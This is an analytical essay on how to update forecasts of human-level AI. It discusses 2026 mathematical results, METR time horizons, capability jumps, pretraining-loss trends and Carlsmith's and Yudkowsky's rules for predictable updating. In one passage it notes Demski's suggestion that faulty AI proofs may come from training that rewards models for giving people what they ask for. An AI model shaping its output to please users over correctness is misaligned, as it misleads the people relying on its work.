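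The definition is harder than it sounds. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that however far one counts, there is always a larger odd number that is not such a sum. He showed that some starting point has no exceptions beyond it, so that starting point is technically a counterexample to the claim. But nobody would describe his theorem that way, since all the work went into proving something about every large odd number.

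By the end of autumn, the evidence contradicted the theory that AI results are especially likely to be counterexamples. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A different definition of "counterexample" might change these percentages, but as long as the same definition covers both groups, AI results are no more likely than human results to be counterexamples.

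Gowers also gave a reason for thinking that language models were not yet better than all humans at every part of mathematics. They are so much faster than people that, if they were better, there would already have been a flood of results. Those results came eight weeks later, so his reason no longer holds. But they don't prove that the models are now better at every part of mathematics, because a system that was better than people only at finding proofs could also produce them.

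Benson-Tilsen and Demski agreed that models fail when asked for a new proof. That observation is now out of date, and so is part of what Benson-Tilsen wrote about analogies in his argument from novelty. In 2023 he expected that, beyond some limit, a trained language model could not recognise or use a new analogy, and he thought this limit lay "well within what humans can do". A favourite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. Sauer, who was stunned, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the trick turned up in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A system that can apply an expert's own method in places that surprise him has no obvious trouble with distant analogies.

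However, Sauer came up with the trick, and Benson-Tilsen's first prediction was about inventing concepts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas". It is still hard to say whether any of those ideas will become concepts that mathematicians use as they use their own, because mathematicians first have to understand them. The line between a new idea and a clever combination of old ones is also not sharp. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that recombining known results can be legitimate research, and human mathematicians do it all the time.

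The prediction about science done "on its own" has partly failed. In the test with 68 problems, Astra worked without human guidance, but people had chosen the problems. The results in mathematics don't bear on the third prediction, because they come from models trained on far more text than any person could read. ARC Prize's games, in which Astra learned unfamiliar rules in fewer moves than most people, are better evidence that a trained model can learn from few examples. But they don't show that developers could have trained Astra on less data.

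Together, the year's results favour Demski's shorter scenario. Producing new proofs was one of the abilities AI lacked in 2025, and it gained that ability within about a year.

Success in mathematics should also change beliefs about how much general intelligence the task needs. Many people would have said in 2024 that proving the Riemann hypothesis required a mind as general as a mathematician's. Professionals still do far better than the best systems of 2026 at much ordinary paid work, so finding proofs, even very hard ones, seems to need less general ability than people supposed. One likely reason is that a computer can check proofs, which makes them easy to train on. But more of the update should be about the machines' intelligence than after Deep Blue's win, because the mathematical results come from the same broad line of development that produced models able to write software and discuss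 poetry.

### When moving the line is honest

If a sceptic stops regarding a task as a sign of general intelligence after a machine succeeds at it, he may be doing what Hofstadter did after Deep Blue, or he may be protecting his opinion. The formula gives one way to tell the difference. His credence that the machine is generally intelligent can stay exactly the same only if he was already certain that a machine without general intelligence would show the behaviour. Even the person in the table who started at 1% has to move to 9%. Someone who lowers his opinion of the task after every success but never raises his opinion of the machine is evading the evidence.

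It also matters whether his new explanation could turn out to be wrong. The theory about counterexamples was an honest attempt to explain AI's success without assuming it had much general ability, because it implied that AI would produce few proofs of general statements. The theory turned out to be false, so anyone who relied on it should now think AI more general than he did in August. "It isn't really creative" can't turn out to be wrong if the speaker decides what creativity means after seeing each result.

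Even an honest sceptic can't keep saying that he misjudged which tasks need general intelligence and still be confident about the next one he names. Suppose he has named three such tasks, and machines without general intelligence have done all three. Applied to this short record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 4/5 that the fourth task he names won't need it either.

The sceptic's record of misjudging which tasks need general intelligence weakens his inferences from failures less than his inferences from successes. In the numerical example, a generally intelligent system always shows the behaviour, so a failure rules out general intelligence even if many earlier signs were misleading. Real people and machines sometimes fail at things they can do, but a persistent failure at something every adult manages is still good evidence that a system is not human-level today. It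 is much weaker evidence that human-level AI is far off. The sceptic would also need a reason to think the missing ability will take a long time to develop, and in 2025 a sceptic could have said that about proving new theorems.

Benson-Tilsen meets these standards fairly well. The simplest protection against evasion is to name the test beforehand, and he named the invention of concepts as the important test before the results of 2026. He could therefore say that solving famous problems doesn't pass it without changing his standard. But he had also counted poor performance on new tasks as evidence for his view. He has lost much of that evidence, so his credence that current methods could lead to AGI soon should rise.

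Enthusiasts can also protect their view from any evidence, by counting every success as ability and every failure as poor motivation. Demski suggested in 2025 that the faulty proofs might come less from a lack of ability than from training that rewards a model for giving people what they ask for. A sceptical commenter on the dialogue replied that explanations of this kind might be right but "also could be cope". Models can now prove new theorems, which fits Demski's suggestion and a plain increase in ability equally well.

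## What a sudden jump in capability says about the distance left

Suppose the guest has satisfied herself that the system's ability is real and fairly broad, though it still can't do everything a capable adult can. Whether human-level AI is near then depends on how likely developers are to supply the rest within ten years. The system she saw that evening was much better than anything she had used before, but a capability jump, an advance larger than expected from the earlier trend, shows only how far AI has just moved. To estimate when it will reach human level, she also needs to know how much was missing before the jump and how fast progress will be after it.

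### Small steps and striking demonstrations

The economist Robin Hanson told AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, that people should not read too much into a striking advance (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). He thought then that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

His main reason was that progress is not very "lumpy". Most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a fairly small share of all citations. The performance of the best locomotive available at each time rose nearly smoothly from about 1800. A big idea also usually needs many small ones before it works, which spreads out its effect.

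Hanson counted earlier booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people mainly pointed to demonstrations of new capabilities as evidence. In 2019 the favourite example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol three years earlier. Hanson agreed that AlphaGo was a sudden jump in capability. But computer science had produced similar jumps for 70 years, so he saw no sign that the pattern had changed.

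The chance that human-level AI arrives surprisingly early depends heavily on the size of the steps needed to reach it. If it needs a single breakthrough that could come at any time, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, or about 5% over ten years. Hanson argued that the chance of finishing in the next few years is much lower if it needs a long series of small advances and researchers have made only half of them.

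A simple model gives an idea of how much lower. Suppose the first half of the work took 70 years, and the second half consists of equal advances that arrive at random at the same average pace. The second half then takes 70 years on average, however many advances it contains, but the chance of finishing early depends heavily on that number.

| Equal advances still needed | Chance of making them all within ten years |
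|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.0003% |

In the first row, an impressive system that isn't the breakthrough should not change the guest's forecast, because the breakthrough is as likely next year as it was before. In the last row, each advance brings human-level AI closer, but a single advance barely changes a forecast that covers only ten years.

Hanson said that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his mind. In 2020 AI Impacts published a search for such cases in the history of technology, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate had arrived at once. It found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first atomic bombs and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that was far larger than any earlier ship but failed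 commercially. The search shows that very large jumps are possible, but the researchers looked where they expected to find jumps, so their counts don't show how common jumps are in technology generally. The *Great Eastern* also illustrates that a jump on one measure may have little practical importance.

Hanson's argument about small steps has held up better than his estimate of the distance. He based that estimate on the views of experienced researchers, who he said agreed almost uniformly that the field was not close. He would have been "very surprised" to find one with broad experience who thought it was almost there. OpenAI's president now says that AGI has arrived, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Hanson also gave a reason to distrust researchers' estimates. In one survey, they put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far in the future as the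 date when computers would be able to do nearly everything.

"Halfway" also depends on the scale. If researchers add the same amount of ability every year and took 70 years to get halfway, they have 70 years to go. But if ability doubles every four months, the halfway point comes only four months before human level, even though progress is smooth.

### Whether progress would stop at human level

In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski compared the writing of successive language models with levels of schooling. He put GPT-1 (2018) at roughly elementary-school level, GPT-2 (2019) at roughly middle-school level and GPT-3 (2020) at roughly high-school level. He put GPT-4 (2023) at about undergraduate level in every subject at once, and Claude 3 Opus, a year later, at about graduate level. He argued that it would be an "odd coincidence" if progress stopped just around human level.

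Benson-Tilsen answered that it needn't be a coincidence, since the models learn from text that humans wrote. A system that learns by imitation may well level off at the ability of the people it imitates. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he first stated it.

He then argued that newer training methods have raised the limit. From 2022, developers also trained models on people's judgements of which answers were better. The limit is then what people can recognise as good, which is often more than they can produce. In practice it is somewhat lower, because the judges work quickly and the model learns their standards imperfectly. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length about problems that a computer can mark, so no person needs to be able to solve them or even recognise a good attempt.

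Mateusz, who attended a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, raised a different objection. He said Demski could propose a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that developers who overlook a weakness can try again. That is a good reason to expect progress to continue, but the guest needs to know how many weaknesses remain and how long each will take to fix, which Demski's reply doesn't address.

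This autumn's mathematical results show that human level is not a ceiling for at least some work that a computer can check. The evidence is weaker for work that depends on judgement, because models are still below human level there, though they are getting closer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago they rated every model clearly below it. However, the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

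If there is no barrier at human level, the guest has one less reason to think that the last part of the work will be unusually slow. She still doesn't know how long it will take at an ordinary pace.

### Jumps that are only apparent

An advance can look sudden because of how people measure it. In the earlier 100-step task, one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the task had 200 steps instead, a system that gets each step right with probability p would complete it correctly with probability p^200.

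| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 200 steps | Number of steps it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2% | 23 |
| 99% | 13% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 37% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 |

When developers raise per-step reliability from 97% to 99%, they remove two thirds of the mistakes, but the system still nearly always fails at the whole job, so few people will be impressed. If they then raise it to 99.9%, the system usually succeeds. A client who tries the system only on this job may think something fundamental has changed, although the developers may have reduced mistakes at the same steady rate throughout.

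The system is suddenly much more useful because the client can now hand over the job, but the next job may not become possible to hand over as quickly. If the system gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish a 2,000-step job only 14% of the time.

A long gap between releases has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes the first model in more than seven months from Google's more powerful range. Argon scored 53 on the company's index of AI ability, 23 points above the previous model in the range. But Google had improved its smaller Flash models in the meantime, and Argon was only 12 points ahead of the latest of those. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53. So a customer who used only Google's more powerful range saw a jump of 23 points, while the best score in the industry did not rise.

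Developers also have new models before the public does. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It considered the model "a substantial step above" Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. If a company trains several versions privately and releases only the last, the public sees their combined progress as a single step, and the pace looks more uneven than it was. Private development also means the best existing system is probably somewhat ahead of the one demonstrated, so the remaining distance is a little shorter than it looks.

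If the guest hadn't tried an AI system for years, that gap may be why she saw a sudden jump. When an ability doubles steadily every four months, someone who checks it every two years will find it 64 times as great each time. If she had ignored AI since 2024, she was right to be surprised and should change her beliefs a lot, because she has two years of news to catch up on. But she should not forecast the next two years as if all that progress had happened overnight.

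### How long a task AI can finish

METR's "time horizon" measure covers all the years she missed. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles the last column of the table above, where the number of steps doubles whenever the error rate halves. So if developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon will grow exponentially without any breakthrough.

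METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 it revised its estimate for recent models to about three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, points out that this raises yearly growth from about threefold to about tenfold. METR had suspected the change earlier, but it had only six data points then.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By METR's report of November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. The horizon went from about five hours to forty, which is three doublings, in the roughly nine months between the two releases. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is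 rough, but it shows no sudden jump. Anyone who had followed these figures would have expected a system about this good in autumn 2026.

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long as a working week. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a year in about 20 months. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, that will take a little over three years. Both are well within the ten years that count as near, so the guest needs to decide whether the horizon measures what she cares about, but not which rate is right.

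There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The human times for the longer tasks are mostly estimates, and the horizon covers mainly work with checkable answers. The horizon is also far shorter on real work, 41 times shorter at Google in Naam's comparison. If both horizons grew equally fast, real work would lag by only about 19 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based forecasts implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether it will.

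### Whether progress sped up in 2026

Another measure, pretraining loss, has no threshold for success. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 60% gives 0.51. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a text the model has not seen, and lower is better.

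In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, measured on its own code, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A backlog at OpenAI may explain what looks like the clearest evidence of a real jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and then used computing power it already had available. METR's two lines imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year over the whole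 four years. If gw is right, that average is probably a better guide to the next few years than the recent 0.156, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

The measurement may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Some of the models also divide text into tokens differently, which can affect the score.

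Even if the loss is falling seven times as fast, AI's abilities may not be growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage does not affect the loss.

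Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the two measures have now diverged in the opposite direction, with the loss breaking from its trend while two indices of overall capability have kept to theirs. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The last widely accepted change in the pace of AI progress came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around then on three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, in which a model gets only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused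 their training on that kind of work.

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of this, but had no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread with later additions. Anthropic may just have gained from large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company has doubled its speed twice. If this explanation is right, the whole industry is moving about twice as fast as before 2024, and an observer who counted both accelerations would wrongly conclude that it was moving four times as fast.

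Google DeepMind reported no such change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work. Decrypt reported in October that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet at the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help a major factor in its recent gains.

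The two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can contribute a great deal to research without speeding it up if the remaining problems are getting harder. The slowest parts of research also limit its overall speed. If AI did half of the work ten times as fast and people did the other half at the old speed, research would go only 1.8 times as fast. Something may also have changed between October and late November, or the executive may have described the company's products more favorably in an interview than the company did in its safety report.

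There is fairly strong evidence for a lasting acceleration since 2024, because the acceleration appears in METR's time horizons and in most of Epoch AI's measures. The evidence for a further sevenfold acceleration in 2026 is weak, because it comes from one company and from a measure that has often not matched ability.

### One jump or a faster pace

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress in several ways to see whether it showed a single jump, a steeper slope or both. dprkay's own guess was a substantial jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but the few public data points fit this combination quite well.

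The distinction affects the guest's forecast. Suppose she used to think that human-level AI was 40 years away at the old pace, and the new system is ten years ahead of the trend. If progress is smooth and returns to the old pace, human-level AI is still 30 years away.

Suppose instead that progress has always consisted of jumps like this one, which arrive at random about once every ten years, with little in between. If this jump reduces the number still needed from four to three, the chance of getting them all within ten years rises from 2% to 8%. She should still think human-level AI is unlikely in that time.

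If the pace has tripled for good, the remaining 30 years of work will take ten, and there is about an even chance that human-level AI is near. Suppose an observer gives a 40% chance that the old pace returns, a 30% chance that progress comes in random jumps, and a 30% chance that the pace has tripled. She should then give about a 17% chance that developers will close the gap within ten years, and 15 of those percentage points come from the tripled pace. If she also gives a 20% chance that the system is already human-level, her credence that human-level AI is near comes to 34%.

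The results are very different if she had thought that human-level AI was only 15 years away, because the same jump then leaves five years of work. On the smooth view, human-level AI was not near before and is near now, even if the pace never changes. On the jumpy view, it now takes one more jump instead of two, so the chance that it is near rises from 26% to 63%. A jump can therefore be more persuasive to someone who believes in smooth progress than to someone who expects surprises, if she already thought most of the work was done.

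## How to update on a demonstration that was expected

Suppose the guest had followed AI progress for years and thought it very likely that by now she could spend an evening with a system like this one. If the evening still doubles her credence that human-level AI is near, she has made a mistake, either beforehand or afterwards.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this mistake in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that whenever a strong new model came out, people tried it, were impressed and became much more worried about AI. That makes sense for people who hadn't expected such a good model so soon. But someone who can already tell that the next model will worry her, and thinks the worry will be justified, has a reason to worry now.

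### Carlsmith's GPT-6

His example concerns the risk that AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In 2023 GPT-6 was still imaginary. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. If it is, she will give catastrophe a credence of 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her credence today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

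Before GPT-6 comes out, though, she can only imagine it, and she may misjudge what she would think after using it. Suppose she guesses that she would put the probability that human-level AI is near at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. She thinks it is 80% likely to be scary smart, so her probability today is 18%. Then GPT-6 comes out and is as smart as she expected, but her probability rises to 50% instead of 20%.

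Carlsmith uses a bet to show how someone could lose money by underestimating how much seeing GPT-6 will change her mind. Before the release, a bookmaker asks her to promise that if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. She agrees because she expects to value the ticket at $20 in that case. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 but has to sell it for $30.

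The bookmaker can then offer to sell the ticket back for $45. She will accept, and she will have lost $15 whether or not the catastrophe happens. If GPT-6 had been disappointing, there would have been no sale, so she could lose money but never make any. He can make the loss certain by adding a side bet at her odds, in which she wins $2 if GPT-6 is scary smart and loses $8 if it isn't. She then loses $13 in the first case and $8 in the second.

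The same bet works with a ticket that pays out if human-level AI exists by a certain date. A ticket on human extinction wouldn't work, because nobody would be alive to collect.

When the real GPT-6 came out, OpenAI's president called it a "generational leap", according to Axios. Readers who remember what they expected of GPT-6 can apply the example to themselves. If they had thought a model this good was likely by 2026, and using it still made human-level AI seem much nearer, they probably made the mistake Carlsmith describes.

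### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

Let N be the claim that human-level AI will exist by a fixed date, and E the claim that the guest will have her brilliant evening. The evening either happens or doesn't, so

P(N) = P(E) × P(N given E) + P(not E) × P(N given not E).

P(N given E) is the credence she should have after the evening, and P(N given not E) is the credence she should have if it never comes. So her credence today must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

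Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described the courts' reasoning in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, because witches try to seem good. If a virtuous life is evidence that she is a witch, a wicked life must be evidence that she isn't. Likewise, someone who would treat an impressive demonstration as evidence that human-level AI is near must treat a disappointing one as evidence that it isn't.

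Suppose the guest is 80% sure that she will have the evening, and thinks it would leave her 60% confident that human-level AI is near. The evening contributes 0.8 × 60%, or 48 points, to the average, so her credence should already be at least 48%, and higher if she would still give human-level AI some chance of being near without the evening.

If she says 30% instead, her credence if the evening doesn't happen would have to be minus 90%, which is impossible, so she has to change at least one of her three numbers. If she changes only one, she can raise today's credence to 48% or more, lower her credence after the evening to 37.5% or less, or lower the probability of the evening to 50% or less. The rule doesn't determine which. If she can't explain why such conversation would be rare in a world where human-level AI is far off, she should probably lower the 60% she gave for her credence after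 the evening.

More generally, her credence after seeing the evidence can't exceed her prior divided by the probability she gave to seeing it. If her prior was 30% and she thought an evening like this one was 50% likely, her credence can rise to 60% at most. If she thought it was 95% likely, her credence can rise only to about 32%, however astonishing the evening feels.

The rule applies only to a fixed claim, and "within ten years" refers to a different period each day. Suppose someone is certain that human-level AI will arrive in the middle of 2040. At the start of 2030, they think it has no chance of arriving within ten years. By the end of that year they are certain that it will, without having learned anything. To check her credence against the rule, the guest should choose a date, such as the end of 2036, and keep to it.

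### How much a credence may be expected to grow

The same reasoning limits how much more confident she can expect to become. Suppose her credence is p, and there is a chance c that it will one day be x times as large. That possibility alone contributes c × xp to the average of her future credences. The other possibilities can't contribute less than zero, so c × xp can't be more than p, and therefore

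c ≤ 1/x.

She should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. These limits apply to the highest credence she ever reaches as well as to her final one, because she could stop following the subject as soon as her credence had doubled or grown tenfold.

A low credence is therefore a stronger claim than it looks. Suppose a sceptic gives human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036, but says he would raise that to 20% if he ever met a machine that talked like a clever friend. He is then committed to at most a 5% chance that he will meet one by 2036.

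The limit also applies to enthusiasts. Someone who is 95% sure that human-level AI will arrive by 2036 thinks there is a 5% chance that it won't, so she should give at most a 10% chance to that doubt ever rising to 50%.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a real case of a near-doubling. Its author had put the chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028 at about 15%, and raised it to just under 30% after seeing how well AI systems now do on very large programming tasks. This is reasonable if the results were a surprise. If the author had been 80% sure of seeing results like these, the earlier estimate should have been at least about 24%.

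### When the direction is predictable

The rule allows people to predict which way their opinion will probably move. In Carlsmith's example, someone is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise. But it can rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

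People should usually expect evidence to move them towards whatever they already think is true. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example in which a hypothesis starts at 50%. On average, its probability will rise to 60% if it is true and fall to 40% if it is false. A sceptic who thinks human-level AI is far off should therefore usually expect to become more sceptical over time. If he privately expects each new model to make him a little less sceptical, his stated credence that human-level AI is near is probably too low.

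There are exceptions, and Carlsmith takes one from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She expects to pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and if she does, her risk will rise to 10%. She can therefore predict that she will become more worried, although she also thinks she will probably survive.

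A sceptic about human-level AI can be in the same position. Suppose he is 80% sure that machines will soon talk brilliantly. If they do, he gives human-level AI by 2036 a 25% chance, and if they don't, he gives it none. His credence is therefore 20%, and he thinks it will probably rise to 25%, even though he doubts that human-level AI will arrive by then. When a machine does talk brilliantly, he can fairly say that he expected it and is still doubtful, but he can't fairly jump to 60%.

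The waterfall example works only because the person in the boat can't hear from upstream how big the waterfall is. If the missing abilities would give some early sign, the sceptic should look for it and become more doubtful each time it fails to appear.

### Many small steps

Someone who follows AI closely should usually change her mind in many small steps. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa illustrates this with a credence that moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. The average number of steps is the starting credence's distance from 0 multiplied by its distance from 100, in percentage points, which is 2,500 starting from 50% and 2,100 from 30%. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, someone who started at 30% would take about four steps a week.

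A commenter called Lawrence objected that evidence needn't arrive in small pieces. If the only evidence were the event itself, a credence would hardly move for years and then jump to certainty. He and Kwa agreed that well-informed people are almost never in this situation, and that the best forecasters make many small changes. So if the guest read about AI every week, stayed at 30% for three years and then went to 60% in one evening, she had probably been ignoring small pieces of evidence.

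Repeated swings in her credence are also suspicious. If she is at 30% after every good evening with the system and back at 20% by the weekend, each rise should have had a probability of at most 2/3, by the 1/x limit. Each fall raises her credence in the opposite claim from 70% to 80%, so it should have had a probability of at most 7/8. Ten such round trips in a row should happen less than 0.5% of the time, so the swings almost certainly come from her moods.

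Carlsmith admits that his view of the risk of catastrophe swings in this way. Grace suggested to him that a person can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If that is the reason, the average of the guest's estimates on good and bad days is probably more accurate than either one.

### Whether to trust the gut

Carlsmith thinks the mistake usually happens because people accept something intellectually long before it feels real to them. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he used the models of early 2023. Around that time, a paper described a simulated village where 25 AI characters organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper made him feel more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation too. But it should hardly have changed his mind, because a friend had told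 him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it.

He found the same fault in his own forecast. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to pose that risk would be developed. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is developed. He was therefore predicting that if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that they would not cause a catastrophe. When he imagined actually facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

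This assumes that the future self's reaction is trustworthy. Carlsmith generally thinks it is, because that self has more information and has seen the demonstration firsthand. Similarly, he says he trusts a soldier, rather than a journalist with the right casualty count, to know what a casualty means.

His own counterexample is a passenger with a fear of flying who knows that a crash will seem far more likely to her once she is on board. She shouldn't raise her estimate today, because she expects the later estimate to be wrong. The equation uses the credence she *should* have after the evidence, and she can treat this as the credence she *will* have only if she expects to react reasonably.

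Familiarity can distort judgement in the opposite direction. When a machine wins at chess or passes a programming job interview, daily life goes on as before for the people watching, so the event can seem too ordinary to be the momentous one they had imagined. Sometimes the calmer reaction is right, as it was with chess. Carlsmith insists that anyone who would defer to a more frightened future self must also be ready to defer to a calmer one. But calm that comes only from a year of getting used to the system is no better as evidence than the initial astonishment.

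His argument for trusting the person who was there is weaker when the question is how near human-level AI is than when it is how dangerous it would be. A soldier knows better than a journalist what a casualty means, but he has no special knowledge of when the war will end. Similarly, the guest can learn from the evening what it would be like to live among such machines, but not how long developers will need to add whatever is missing.

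She should therefore try to name something the system did that she had thought unlikely. If she can, she should update on it. If the demonstration went as she had predicted and only made human-level AI feel more real, she has learnt nothing new about when it will arrive. Either her old credence was right and she should return to it, or it never reflected what she already knew.

A gut reaction to a demonstration can be right about what AI can now do, even if it is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, incremental progress had crossed "an invisible capability line", making many harder coding problems suddenly solvable. He may well have been right, since steady gains in reliability can have this effect. But by November he had published *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. After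 three such moments in a year, he should expect a fourth, and it should change his forecast much less than the first did.

### Barnett's bet

In April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AGI might be only a few years away. By the end of that year Barnett expected to lose, according to a dated note on the offer. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu did so in December.

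Barnett explained why he changed his mind in *Updating my AI timelines*. He had thought it would be hard to get a language model to reason reliably through a long series of steps, where one misunderstanding can ruin the result. Using language models, including ChatGPT, persuaded him that this was about as hard as summarising a document, which they were already learning to do. He attributed the change to "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than to major new abilities in the model behind ChatGPT.

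In the comments he added that he had tried GPT-3 before, but had never been good at writing prompts for it, and its side of a conversation was often incoherent. ChatGPT showed him that GPT-3 had been stronger than he thought. This changed his mind more than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. (He may have given the new model too little credit. Another commenter had found that an earlier version gave nonsense answers half the time to puzzles about cause and effect, which ChatGPT handled well.)

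An impressive demonstration can justify a large update for an observer who was unsure what existing systems could do, even if the system contains nothing new. The update should be smaller for someone who already knew. One commenter reported essentially the same observations of ChatGPT but did not shorten his forecast. He already expected AGI between 2032 and 2042.

Some of Barnett's ignorance was avoidable. His own forecasting model had implied that language models would reach human level by 2030, but he hadn't believed it. In hindsight, he thought he perhaps should have. Like Carlsmith, he made the mistake of needing to see a chatbot before taking seriously the information he already had.

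The demonstration was also only one of his reasons. He had come to expect larger training budgets and shorter regulatory delays, and had seen nearly everyone else's forecasts get shorter. Even then, his median date for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year was 2047, though he thought AGI might come much sooner, depending on the definition. A demonstration can therefore change a forecast greatly and still leave the predicted date more than ten years away.

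### Surprised in the same direction for decades

*Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) shows that a person who keeps revising her forecast in the same direction may be reasoning correctly, even though she seems to be breaking the rule.

They studied professional forecasts of American interest rates and economic growth. These forecasts are known to be too high or too low for years at a time, and one error tends to predict the next. Economists have often concluded that the forecasters fail to use the information they have. But the standard tests assume that forecasters already know the process that produces the numbers, when they actually have to learn it from the data.

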